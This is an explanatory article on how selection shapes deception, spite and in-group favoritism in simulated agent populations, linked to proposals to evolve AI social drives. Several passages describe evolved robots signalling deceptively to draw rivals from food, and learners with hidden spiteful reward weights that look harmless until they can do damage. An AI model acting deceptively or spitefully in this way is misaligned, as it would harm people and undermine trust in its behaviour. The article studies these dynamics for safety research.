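# Evolution of deception, spite and in-group favoritism in simulated agent populations

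## How selection shapes social behavior in a simulated population

An evolutionary simulation is a computer program that lets a population of artificial agents interact, scores each one, and builds the next generation from copies of the high scorers, with small random changes. After a few hundred generations, the population consists of agents whose ancestors scored well, and their behavior shows what it took to score well in that world. Biologists use these simulations to test ideas about how animal behavior evolved, and engineers use them to find controllers for robots and, more recently, settings for learning systems.

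Behavior counts as social when it changes another agent's score. In some simulated populations, the agents evolve to share food or to point each other toward it. In others, they mislead their competitors, accept lower scores to hurt them, or help only agents that look like themselves. The researchers seldom specified either outcome, but chose a scoring rule, a way of grouping the agents and a way of picking parents, and the social behavior followed from those choices. These results have begun to interest people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, because a few of them have considered evolving an AI system's social drives instead of writing them by hand.

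### One generation, step by step

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) used simulated robots to watch communication evolve, because highly social animals breed too slowly. They simulated 1,000 small robots at a time, in 100 colonies of ten. Each robot drove on two tracks and had a camera that saw in all directions and a ring that could glow blue. Its arena, three meters square, contained a food source and a poison source. Both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the shade of the paper under each source.

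The first generation starts with random genomes. Each genome is a string of 240 bits that determines how a robot's sensors control its tracks and light. Random bits give the robot no information about how to move or what food is, so most of these robots presumably do nothing useful.

The robots in each colony then interact in ten one-minute trials, during which the program checks every robot twenty times a second. At each check, a robot gains a point if it is on the food and loses one if it is on the poison. Its total over all ten trials is its fitness, which determines how many copies of an agent, or of one of its parts, enter the next generation.

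In one version of the experiment, the program then selects the best 200 of the 1,000 robots and discards the rest. It draws random pairs from these 200 and, for one pair in twenty, splices the two genomes together at a random point. It keeps one genome from each pair and flips each bit with a probability of 1%, an average of 2.4 flips per genome. The resulting genomes control the next 1,000 robots, and the process repeats.

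Floreano and colleagues ran 500 generations for each set of conditions and repeated the run 20 times from new random genomes, because mutation is random and two runs under identical rules can end differently. Selection and mutation did produce robots that could find food. Even with the blue lights disabled, more than half of the evolved robots found it within 30 seconds. Physical robots loaded with evolved genomes behaved as the simulated ones had.

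Some simulations have no explicit score. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes work by Walsman and his team, whose agents survive or die on a grid with resources and obstacles. An agent's fitness in such a world is the number of descendants it leaves.

### What the genome can hold

The simplest genome holds a fixed action rule, such as "cooperate with agents of my own color and defect against all others". The rule takes only a few bits, and the agent follows it for life. The researcher can count exactly how many agents follow each rule in each generation, but the population can never evolve a behavior that the researcher did not include in the set of possible rules.

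A genome can instead hold the settings of a neural controller, a small network that turns sensor readings into movements. The robots above had one with ten inputs and three outputs. Each of the 30 connections between them has a weight between −1 and 1, set by eight bits of the genome. To compute an output, the network multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the results. If the sum for the third output is above zero, the blue ring lights up. The design has no explicit rule for signaling at food, but a large positive weight from the food sensor to the light makes a robot more likely to light up there, and a large negative weight makes it less likely. The weights stay fixed during the robot's life, so adaptation happens only between generations.

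In the remaining design, the genome holds a reward function, and the agent learns its behavior from it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that brought reward. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) separates two time scales. In the inner loop, each agent learns during its life while its reward function stays fixed. The outer loop selects and mutates reward functions across generations. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a general pattern, in which a slow but accurate test, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains a fast learner.

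In Wang and colleagues' system, an agent's total reward is the sum of its reward from the environment and an intrinsic reward, which a small network inside the agent computes from inputs that track how well each player is doing. In a simplified version, the intrinsic reward is w times the reward of one other agent, and evolution sets w. If w is 0.5, the agent will learn to give up one apple whenever that brings the other agent more than two. If w is −0.5, it will learn to give up one apple whenever that makes the other lose more than two. A negative weight is a spiteful preference, and an agent with one can look harmless until it has a chance to do damage.

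Such an agent learns to increase its reward, which may differ from its fitness. The outer loop keeps a reward function because learners with that function scored well in the environments where they were evaluated. In a different environment, the same reward function may produce quite different behavior.

### Hamilton's table and Hamilton's rule

The vocabulary for social behavior comes from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, who in the 1960s and 1970s classified acts by their effect on the fitness of the actor and the recipient.

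| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

The entries refer to net effects over a lifetime, not motives. An agent that shoves a rival away from food and eats the food itself is selfish, however nasty the act looks, because the agent gains fitness overall. Spite is behavior that lowers another's fitness at a net fitness cost to the actor.

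It is easy to see how the acts in the top row could spread, but altruism is harder to explain because an agent that harms itself to help others should leave fewer copies of itself. Hamilton proposed that the agent receiving the help may also carry the genes that cause it. Under his rule, a social trait spreads when rB exceeds C, where r is the relatedness between actor and recipient, B is the effect on the recipient's fitness, and C is the reduction in the actor's fitness.

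Suppose an agent can give up 2 points of fitness to add 6 points to another's. If the recipient is a full sibling, their relatedness r is one half and the weighted benefit rB is 3, which exceeds the 2 points given up, so the gene for giving spreads. If the recipient is a half-sibling, r is one quarter and rB is only 1.5, so the gene dies out, even though each gift adds three times as much fitness as it removes.

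Spite fits the same inequality with a negative B. The product rB can then exceed a positive C only if r is also negative, meaning the recipient is less likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) give each learning agent a genotype and model its reward on inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure that counts effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness. When an agent shares genes with its neighbors, its reward therefore depends partly on how well they do.

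### Relatedness, assortment and the level of selection

The r in the rule is a statistical measure of how much more likely a recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. Relatedness usually comes from family ties, but a simulation can set it by design. Floreano and colleagues produced r = 1 by breeding 100 new genomes and cloning each one ten times to fill a colony. They produced r = 0 by breeding 1,000 different genomes and distributing them randomly among the colonies.

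Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each helper gives up 2 points to give its partner 6. If p is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and q is the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper, then helpers average 6p − 2 points and non-helpers average 6q. Helpers do better when 6(p − q) is greater than 2, or when p − q is greater than one third. For the helping gene, p − q is the relatedness, so this is Hamilton's rule again. If agents meet at random, p equals q, and helpers average 2 points less than non-helpers no matter how common helpers are.

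The gap between p and q reflects assortment, the tendency of like strategies to meet each other more often than chance (positive) or less often (negative). Positive assortment arises when offspring stay near their parents, even if agents can't recognize kin. A programmer can also impose it. In one set-up, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank into the same game. They had noted that, according to evolutionary theory, evolving reward functions in a randomly mixing population does not lead to altruism.

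A designer can also choose whether the program selects parents by their own scores (individual-level selection) or by their group's score (group-level selection). In the colony version of the robot experiment, the program ranked the 100 colonies by average performance and drew parents at random from the best 20, so a poor forager in a good colony could still reproduce. If a robot in a colony of ten makes the gift described earlier, giving up 2 points so that another receives 6, its own score falls by 2 but the colony's average rises by 0.4. Under individual-level selection among unrelated robots, the gift lowers the giver's chance of reproducing and raises a rival's, whereas under colony-level selection it improves the chances of every robot in the colony, including the giver.

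### Cues, signals and functional deception

Agents often affect one another through information, and biologists distinguish between cues and signals. A cue is anything a receiver can use as a guide, even though it did not evolve for that purpose. A signal is an act or trait that evolved because of the response it draws from receivers.

The blue lights in the robot experiment seem to have changed from a cue into a signal. When Floreano and colleagues forced robots to flash at random, blue light was most concentrated near the food because robots gathered there, so robots evolved to use it as a cue and approach it. Once evolution could also change when a robot lit up, the light could become a signal. Flashing carried no direct penalty, but only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that honestly signaled its location risked losing its place.

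In colonies of unrelated robots under individual-level selection, the robots evolved to emit blue light mostly when far from the food, yet in most runs other robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that this drew competitors away from the food. The runs with random flashing support the first half of this explanation.

Functional deception is a signal that benefits its sender by leading receivers to act against their own interest. It does not require intention, so a network of 30 weights can deceive in this sense even though it cannot store a belief about what another robot believes. An agent may also benefit from staying quiet. When selection leads agents to give off less information that others could use, this is called information suppression. It does not mislead anyone, but it can leave a group as badly informed as deception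 would.

### Favoring insiders and harming outsiders

Many simulations give each agent a tag, a visible, heritable marker that has no effect of its own but lets agents tell groups apart. Ethnocentric agents cooperate with agents that share their tag and defect against all others. Humanitarian agents cooperate with everyone.

In most of these games, defecting means withholding help. With the numbers used above, an ethnocentric agent that meets an outsider keeps its 2 points, and the outsider's score doesn't change. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 3 from the outsider leaves the outsider worse off than if they had never met. Both behaviors widen the gap between the groups, so a researcher who records only that gap cannot tell favoritism from aggression.

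Whether such harm counts as spite depends on its total effect on the attacker's chance of reproducing. If only 200 of 1,000 agents become parents, an attack that pushes a rival down the ranking can lift the attacker into the top 200, which would make the attack selfish rather than spiteful.

Human psychology may contain a similar split. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that people have an innate "Sympathy Reward", which makes a friend's pleasure feel good, and a sign-flipped "Schadenfreude Reward", which makes an enemy's suffering feel good. He thinks AI designers can and should leave the second one out. Designers can do this when they write the reward function by hand, but a search that selects only for fitness will keep whichever of the two raised the score.

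### The proposal to evolve social drives

Human compassion and the desire for other people's approval evolved through mutation and selection, and nobody can yet write them as code. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) says no one knows what reward function would lead a powerful reinforcement-learning agent to care about people's welfare. He illustrates the difficulty with lying: a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can only react to the lies it detects. Human innate drives nevertheless lead to compassion and norm-following at least some of the time, and in *Reward Function Design* he says that they seem to be an existence proof that suitable reward functions are possible. Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out how these drives operate and then adapt them for machines.

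*Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) proposes simulating or mimicking human evolution to create a superintelligent successor, if alignment by design proves intractable and if human evolution robustly produces something close to human values. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and it is "aligned" if its goals fit human values.) Kwa had spent about 25 hours on the idea and gave it a less than 20% chance of being a good one. He singles out the problem of training competitiveness, roughly whether such a project could keep pace with AI developers who use cheaper methods.

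If selection among social agents robustly produced care for others, a rerun of evolution could get many details wrong and still succeed. Hamilton's rule gives some reason to doubt this, since a modest change in relatedness (r) can determine whether the same act of giving spreads or dies out. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, also stresses that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. It reports an argument from optimists, who expect AI systems to lack a human-like desire for dominance because natural selection did not make them. That argument does not apply to an AI whose drives are evolved through selection for fitness.

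Evidence on how robust the process is comes from models that range from abstract equations to learning agents. With a few equations or a grid of agents that follow fixed rules, a researcher can trace exactly why a behavior spread, but such agents have little in common with a modern AI system. Robots with evolved controllers lie somewhere in between. Agents that learn from evolved reward functions are closest to the proposal, but it is harder to tell which feature of the set-up caused a result. The meaning of spite also changes across these models. In an equation, it means giving up some of one's own fitness to lower another's. In a learning agent, what evolves may be a negative weight on another agent's reward, which doesn't affect anyone's fitness until the agent acts on it.

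## Mathematical models and simulations of spite

Agents that give up points to hurt others spread in several models, although they would seem to have even worse prospects than altruists because nobody obviously gains from what they do. Selection depends on relative scores, so an agent can lose points and still get ahead if its rivals lose more on average. Whether they do depends first on how many rivals there are.

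### Negative relatedness in a finite population

Relatedness compares a recipient with a random member of the population. Whether that random member could be the actor itself matters in a small population but hardly at all in a large one. In a population of N agents without close kin, relatedness can be scaled to average zero across all agents, including the actor. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, so the values for the other N − 1 agents must add up to −1, an average of −1/(N − 1) each. That average is −1/9 in a population of ten and −1/999 in a population of 1,000.

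Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, credit this idea to a 1970 paper by Hamilton. Once the comparison includes the actor, he saw, the actor is negatively related to everyone else, and most strongly so in small populations. Hamilton's rule does the rest. If an agent pays c to inflict harm h, then B is −h and rB is h/(N − 1). The harmful behavior spreads when h/(N − 1) exceeds c, which means when

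h > (N − 1)c.

An agent that gives up 1 point must therefore destroy more than 9 points in a population of 10, and more than 999 in a population of 1,000. The harm can fall on one victim or several, since only the total matters.

### Relative scores

The same threshold can be derived without genetics. Suppose an agent's success depends on the gap between its own score and the average score of its rivals. In a population of N agents, an attack that lowers the attacker's score by c and the victim's by h lowers the rivals' average by h/(N − 1), so the gap moves in the attacker's favor when h/(N − 1) is greater than c. If c is 1 and h is 12, an attack among ten agents lowers the rivals' average by 1.33, and the attacker gains a third of a point relative to that average. Among 1,000 agents, the average falls by only 0.012, so the attacker loses almost a full point relative to it.

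A program that keeps its population at a fixed size makes scores relative in this way, even if the programmer did not intend it. Suppose every agent has 100 points and the program copies agents into the next generation in proportion to their scores, so each leaves one copy on average. Then one agent gives up one point to harm others.

| Total harm inflicted | Attacker's expected copies, N = 10 | Attacker's expected copies, N = 1,000 |
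|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 9 points | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 50 points | 1.043 | 0.991 |
| 999 points | impossible (rivals have 900) | 1.000 |

In the population of ten, the attacker breaks even at exactly 9 points. In the population of 1,000, each rival has only 100 points to lose, so the attacker would have to wipe out ten of them to come out ahead.

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept of evolutionary stability to finite populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot do better than the residents when everyone else uses it. In an infinite population, a mutant and a resident face practically the same opponents. In a finite one, residents sometimes meet the mutant, but the mutant never meets itself, so a mutant that hurts its opponents can lower its own payoff and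 still do better than the residents. The stable strategies under this definition are those players would choose if each tried to maximize the difference between its own payoff and its rivals'. Such a player will accept a lower payoff if doing so lowers its rivals' payoffs by enough.

### Spite in populations that grow and shrink

Hamilton did not expect this kind of spite to matter much in nature. He argued that a population small enough for it must already be in danger, and that a spiteful mutation would act like "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Smead and Forber (2019) tested this argument in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*. In a 2013 model with changing population size, they had found that unconditional spite could evolve in any finite population, sometimes stabilizing itself by limiting the population's growth. But that model was deterministic,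 so it left out the possibility that a small population dies out by chance.

The agents play the Prisoner's Delight, a game in which a player can give up c of its own payoff to reduce its partner's by h. The table gives the payoff to the player in the left-hand column.

| | Partner is social | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | h + c | c |
| **Spiteful** | h | 0 |

A player loses c by being spiteful, whatever the partner does, so spite dies out in a large, randomly mixing population. In a small population, spite outperforms social behavior under the condition derived above, which Smead and Forber write as N < h/c + 1.

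In each generation, an agent reproduces with a probability equal to its average payoff plus 0.1. It dies with a probability equal to the current number of agents divided by the carrying capacity. Smead and Forber set the harm at 0.7, varied the cost from 0.01 to 0.05, and started each run with one to ten agents of each type. After 10,000 generations, they checked whether one type made up more than 80% of the population.

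At a cost of 0.01, spite has the advantage in populations of up to 70 agents. The rules for birth and death imply that, with a carrying capacity of 200, an all-social population levels off at about 162 agents and an all-spiteful one at about 20. Spite therefore has the advantage in the spiteful population but not in the social one, so whichever behavior becomes established first tends to keep the population at a size that favors it. At a cost of 0.05, the limit drops to 14 agents, so a spiteful population, which would still settle at about 20, is too large for spite to have the advantage.

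Consistent with this, spite took over most often in simulations with a carrying capacity of 200 and a low cost. At 400, social behavior usually took over. At 100, where an all-spiteful population levels off at only about ten agents, spiteful populations tended to go extinct after a brief period when deaths outnumbered births. Hamilton was therefore right about the smallest populations, but spite can persist for thousands of generations in a range of larger ones. Spite probably benefited from every run starting with at most 20 agents, a size at which low-cost spite already had the advantage.

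### Why larger benefits can favor spite

In such a game, the spiteful agent often does harm by withholding a benefit. A larger benefit means greater harm, but the agent may lose no more by withholding it. Forber and Smead (2014) concluded in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior* that raising the benefits of cooperation can make cooperation less likely to evolve, even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice for the individual player.

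*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) models agents that receive b from a prosocial partner but only the baseline of 1 from a spiteful one. Spite therefore harms the partner by b − 1, and the spiteful agent loses c. In a population of N agents, selection favors spite when b exceeds (N − 1)c + 1. With c = 0.1, this threshold is 10.9 for 100 agents and 3.4 for 25. A prosocial agent cannot receive its own gift, so any increase in the gift's value goes entirely to its competitors.

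Forber and Smead call this the "spite effect", and they separate it from a second effect, which depends on chance. As b rises, everyone's fitness rises, and a fixed cost of 0.1 matters less. If half of 100 agents are prosocial and the advantage that spite gets from the small population is removed, a spiteful agent's fitness is 6.7% lower than a prosocial agent's when b is 2, but only 0.7% lower when b is 26. Selection against spite becomes so weak that chance mostly decides which behavior takes over. In simulations without the spite effect, the proportion of populations that ended up spiteful approached one half as b grew, but selection never favored spite.

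Heydon looked for conditions that would weaken the paradox and found two partial solutions. In the first, two spiteful agents that meet suffer an extra loss, for example because they fight and injure each other. In the second, two prosocial agents that meet gain an extra benefit, as when two hunters bring down prey that neither could kill alone. Both make it harder for selection to favor spite, but her inequalities imply that they do so at different stages of an invasion.

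In a population of 100 agents with a basic cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 26, well above the threshold of 10.9, suppose that spiteful pairs incur an extra cost of 1. Selection still favors spite while there are 16 or fewer spiteful agents, because the first few rarely meet each other and so rarely incur that cost. If prosocial pairs earn an extra benefit of 1 instead, selection favors spite only while there are 16 or fewer prosocial agents. A lone spiteful agent misses the extra benefit in every meeting, so it cannot easily invade. Rewarding mutual help therefore protects a population that is already prosocial, while the extra cost of mutual spite can only stop spite from spreading beyond a minority.

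With either change, spite can still take over by chance if b keeps rising while the extra cost or benefit stays the same, because the relative difference in fitness shrinks toward zero.

### Harm aimed at agents with a different signal

Small populations favor spite because an agent cannot meet itself, so a spiteful agent meets slightly fewer spiteful partners than a social agent does. This is weak negative assortment, and other sources of negative assortment can have the same effect in a large population. If agents meet a different type with probability a, and a random partner otherwise, spite spreads when a is greater than c/h. In a population of N agents that meet at random, a is 1/(N − 1), which gives the threshold above.

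Agents can also choose whom to harm. Smead and Forber added a conditionally spiteful strategy to their fluctuating populations, whose carriers harm everyone who plays a different strategy and treat each other well. They ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 generations for each of many combinations of cost and carrying capacity. Conditional spite predominated in at least 89.1% of the runs for every combination. Even when the cost was a third of the harm (0.1 compared with 0.3), it predominated in 79.7% of populations with a carrying capacity of 400 after 100,000 generations.

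Those runs started with a few conditionally spiteful agents. When Smead and Forber started runs without the strategy and let it arise by mutation, it took much longer to predominate. With a harm of 0.7, a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 200, it predominated in 2.4% of populations after 10,000 generations and in 61.7% after a million.

The assumption that agents can recognize their own strategy without error is also generous. In the next version, each agent sends one of two signals before the game and chooses its behavior according to the signal it receives. The signals have no fixed connection with behavior, so an always-social agent can send the same signal as a conditionally spiteful one. Two signals to send and two possible responses to each signal received make eight strategies. The table groups these strategies by how they treat others and shows their average shares over the first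 100,000 generations of 1,000 simulations, with a carrying capacity of 200.

| Cost of harming | Always social | Harm only the other signal | Always spiteful | Harm only their own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57% | 42% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 62% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 51% | 35% | 4% |

Strategies that harm only agents with the other signal have no advantage here. If everyone in a population sends the same signal, a conditionally spiteful agent never harms anyone and scores the same as an always-social agent. If mutants with the other signal keep appearing, harming them makes it score slightly worse. In individual runs, always-social and conditionally spiteful strategies nevertheless replaced one another as the most common type, and each could dominate for many generations. Smead and Forber attribute the success of conditional spite to chance and to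 the small amount of negative assortment in a finite population.

An observer who saw only the population's behavior could not distinguish these phases. The agents would treat each other well in both, until a newcomer arrived with the wrong signal. Smead and Forber suggest this as one of several possible explanations for the origin of punishment, since a population that already harms outsiders could later direct the same behavior at rule-breakers.

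Conditional spite also avoids much of the extinction problem, because its carriers do not harm one another. In the version with signals, the risk returned when the cost of harming others was very low. At a cost of 0.01 and a carrying capacity of 100, all 1,000 populations died out before generation 100,000.

### Fair offers that arise through spite

Negative assortment can also produce behavior that looks like the opposite of spite. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a resource, and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. A responder that cares only about its own payoff should accept any positive amount, and a proposer that knows this should offer very little. But people in experiments often make fair offers and reject unfair ones, and many explanations connect this with altruism.

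*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) simplifies the ultimatum game so that a proposer either offers half or keeps 90%, and a responder either accepts any offer or rejects unfair ones. This leaves four strategies. Forber and Smead use the term "spiteful" for the one that makes unfair offers and rejects them from others, which does as much damage as it can to every opponent.

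The simulations covered 10,000 populations with random starting mixtures of strategies at each level of assortment. Population size was unlimited, and strategies became more common in proportion to their success. When agents met at random, 71% of the populations ended with everyone making unfair offers and accepting them. The rest ended with only fair proposers, some of whom would have rejected an unfair offer. Positive assortment, which usually helps altruism, had almost no effect on these outcomes. Two unfair agents that accept each other's offers take turns receiving 90% and 10%, so on average they do as well as two fair ones.

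Negative assortment had a much larger effect. When a responder rejects an unfair offer, the responder loses 0.1 (c) and the proposer loses 0.9 (h). Spite can therefore invade the unfair population once negative assortment (a) exceeds c/h, or about 0.11, which is roughly its level in a population of ten.

| Negative assortment | All unfair and accepting | Only fair proposers | Spiteful and fair agents together | Average share of fair offers |
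|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

The three middle columns show the proportion of populations that reached each outcome. Above the threshold, the unfair outcome disappears and the share of fair offers doubles. Spite causes this because spiteful responders cannot gain as much against fair proposers. When a responder rejects an equal split, both players lose the same amount, so the responder gains no relative advantage. Fair agents survive alongside spiteful ones, although in this outcome the fair agents would accept an unfair offer themselves.

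When one birth in a thousand carries a random mutation, the populations made up only of fair proposers no longer last. Fair offers then fall to 0.1% without negative assortment and settle at 47% at an assortment of 0.15, so only spite keeps them common under these conditions.

The increase in fair offers comes with wasted resources and widespread spite. In Forber and Smead's equations, about 54% of agents in the mixed populations are spiteful at an assortment of 0.15. When two spiteful agents meet, each rejects the other's offer and both leave with nothing, whereas the unfair population wasted no resources. A researcher who measured only the share of fair offers would see an improvement and miss the spiteful majority. Beyond a certain point, more negative assortment makes fair offers less common again, while the spiteful share keeps rising.

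Forber and Smead set the assortment by hand and applied the same amount to every strategy, which they describe as an idealization. Real agents that seek out particular partners might produce different amounts of assortment for different strategies.

### Agents that learn whom to meet

In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker and colleagues (2021) asked whether agents would create that negative assortment by their own choices. They put 50 agents in a network, half social and half spiteful, and had them play the Prisoner's Delight with payoffs scaled so that h + c = 1. Two social agents thus get 1 each, and two spiteful agents get nothing.

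In every round, each agent picks one other agent to visit, and the two play. The visitor then adds its payoff to the weight of its link with that host, so it becomes more likely to return to hosts that gave it high payoffs. Existing weights shrink by 1% per round. Occasionally, an agent compares itself with one of its partners and copies that partner's strategy if the partner had a higher average payoff per meeting. Fulker and colleagues ran each set of conditions 200 times, for a million rounds each time.

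Every population ended up with only one type of agent, and that type was spiteful when the harm to the victim was large enough relative to the spiteful agent's own loss. Agents of both types learned to visit social agents, because they were more rewarding hosts. Spiteful agents therefore had few visitors and met mostly social partners. Social agents had many visitors, and the spiteful ones lowered their average payoff.

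In a simplified version, one can calculate when a single spiteful agent can spread. The spiteful agent visits one social host, nobody visits it, and its average payoff is h. The host typically has three meetings. It gets 1 from visiting a social agent, 1 from being visited by a social agent, and c from the spiteful visitor. If the harm is 0.8 and the cost 0.2, the spiteful agent averages 0.8 and the host averages 2.2 divided by 3, or 0.73, so the host may copy the spiteful visitor. Other social agents still average 1, but the host stays social if it copies one of them.

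In general, the spiteful agent has the advantage over its host when 3h − c is greater than 2. Because h and c add up to 1, the harm h must be more than three times the cost c. Under random mixing in a population of 50, the harm would have to be more than 49 times the cost. Once spite has taken over, every agent gets 0 from each meeting instead of the 1 it got before.

Social agents in this network assort positively, mostly meeting each other, while spiteful agents assort negatively, avoiding their own type. Averaged over the whole population, the two roughly cancel out. The usual condition for spite to spread, that overall negative assortment exceeds c/h, is therefore not met in some populations where spite does spread. Detecting whether spite could spread requires measuring assortment separately for each strategy.

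The result depends heavily on whether agents compare average or total payoffs. In the example above, the host collects 2.2 points in total and its attacker only 0.8. When Fulker and colleagues had agents copy whoever had the higher total payoff, spite died out quickly and every population became social. Spite also failed to take over when old links faded ten times more slowly, because agents did not forget former friends who had turned spiteful. When agents reproduced in proportion to their success instead of imitating one another, spite still emerged fairly often, though less reliably.

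### Spite or disguised selfishness

Researchers disagree about whether much of this should be called spite. In the earlier example with ten agents, an attacker that gave up 1 point to make another agent lose 50 could expect 1.043 copies of itself, compared with one if it had not attacked. Hamilton's classification would make this attack selfish, because it increased the attacker's expected number of offspring even though it reduced its points.

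Patel and colleagues argue that this holds for indiscriminate harm in general. They build on Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, and divide the population into the actor, the victims, and the bystanders who benefit because the victims now compete less. In a population of constant size, the effects on all three must add up to zero. The actor's relatedness to its victims is then

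R = (Q₁ − Q₂)/(1 − Q₂),

where Q₁ is the probability that the actor shares a gene with a victim, and Q₂ is the same probability for a bystander. An actor that picks its victims at random is equally similar to both groups, so Q₁ equals Q₂ and R is zero. Harm can then spread only if the actor itself gains from it.

The negative relatedness of −1/(N − 1) appears when the calculation includes the actor among the bystanders. In the example, the attack removes 51 points from the competition, including the 1 point the attacker loses. All ten agents share the benefit, about 5 points each, so the attacker gains more than it loses. Hamilton's original method correctly predicts that the behavior will spread, but it counts the attacker's gain as an effect on relatives.

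Patel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the model in Knowlton and Parker's *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979). In this model, animals can claim more land than they need, which lowers their own fertility but keeps others from breeding. Patel and colleagues find the same stable territory size, which shrinks in proportion as the population grows, but they classify the behavior as selfish because the owner's offspring face less competition for space. They also consider male fig wasps, which fight more fiercely when there are fewer males in a fig. They argue that this fighting is better described as extreme selfishness than as spite if the males do not spare their relatives.

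Researchers can agree on which behavior will evolve and still disagree about whether to call it spite. Patel and colleagues report that Krupp (2013) would instead classify a harmful act by its primary effects alone, leaving out the later benefit from reduced competition. Holding a large territory would then count as spiteful if it reduced the holder's fertility.

Attacks are also harder to classify as spiteful when the population size can change. In Smead and Forber's fluctuating populations, an attacker immediately lowers its own chance of reproducing, because that chance depends on its own payoff. But it gains a larger share of the population, or benefits later, when fewer births reduce crowding. Whether the attack is spiteful therefore depends on whether fitness means the number of offspring or the share of the next generation.

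Someone designing a selection process needs different remedies for strict spite and disguised selfishness. Strict spite requires agents to direct harm at those less similar to them. Smead and Forber's conditional strategies come closest to this, and agents using them could no longer pick out targets if the designer removed the signals. Disguised selfishness doesn't depend on recognition, because an agent that harms whoever is nearest can benefit from weaker competitors even if all agents look identical.

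To prevent that, the designer has to change how many agents compete for the same places. That number is the N in the threshold, and it may be far smaller than the total number of agents in the program. If a designer splits 1,000 agents into groups of ten and each group fills its own ten places in the next generation, an agent that gives up 1 point has to inflict more than 9 points of harm to pass the threshold. If the agents meet in groups of ten but compete for places with all 1,000, it has to inflict more than 999.

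Even a large pool does not fully prevent spite, because these thresholds assume that agents reproduce in proportion to their scores. When only the top scorers reproduce, an agent just below the cutoff might displace the one above it by taking only a few points from it. The designer could instead base an agent's number of copies on how its own score compares with a fixed standard, so that it gains nothing when a rival does badly. The population would then grow or shrink with the scores, and any limit on its size would make the agents compete for places again.

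## Grid simulations of in-group favoritism

Agents in the models of spite sacrifice some of their own fitness to hold rivals back, but in many other simulations they do so to help other agents, mostly those of their own color. The standard model comes from *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by Ross Hammond and the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Other researchers have since tested which of its assumptions produce the favoritism.

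### The Hammond-Axelrod model

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Its edges wrap around, so every cell has four neighbors. Each cell holds at most one agent, and agents never move. Each agent inherits a tag in one of four colors, a rule for neighbors of its own color, and a rule for neighbors of any other color. The two rules combine to make four possible strategies.

| Strategy | Neighbors of its own color | Neighbors of other colors |
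|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses |
| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps |

The grid starts empty, and the program then repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. One new agent with random traits appears in a random empty cell.
2. The program resets every agent's chance of reproducing to 12%. Each agent then helps or refuses each of its neighbors. Helping costs the helper 1 percentage point of its own chance and adds 3 points to the neighbor's.
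3. In random order, each agent gets one chance to place a copy of itself in an empty cell next to it. If all four cells are full, it has no offspring in that cycle. Each trait mutates with a probability of 0.5%.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%.

An agent therefore lives for ten cycles on average, and about 98.5% of offspring are exact copies of their parent. Since the 12% chance of reproducing is higher than the 10% chance of dying, even a population in which nobody helps will grow as long as there is room. Competition for space becomes important only when the grid fills up.

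Hammond and Axelrod ran the model for 2,000 cycles and averaged the results over the last 100. In those cycles, 76% of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected if traits were random, and 74% of interactions were cooperative. Humanitarians made up about 15% of the population, selfish agents about 8% and traitors about 2%. Doubling or halving the size of the grid, the number of tags, the length of the run or the amount by which helping reduced an agent's chance of reproducing did not change this pattern much.

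The amount of cooperation depends on how many points an agent loses by helping. When it loses 2 points instead of 1, 56% of interactions are cooperative if agents can tell colors apart, but only 14% are if they cannot.

### A border between two colors

Offspring stay next to their parents and rarely mutate, so the grid fills with patches of agents that share a color and a strategy. Interactions at the edge of a patch differ from those inside it because agents at the edge also have neighbors from other patches.

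A selfish mutant that appears inside a blue ethnocentric patch gets help from its neighbors because it is also blue. With three of them around it and one empty cell, it has a 21% chance of reproducing, compared with 18% for an ethnocentric agent in the same position. The mutant's line spreads at first, and the blue agents' ability to recognize colors doesn't stop it. But the mutant's offspring settle next to it and don't help either, so the agents in a growing selfish patch soon have mostly selfish neighbors, and their chance of reproducing falls back toward 12%.

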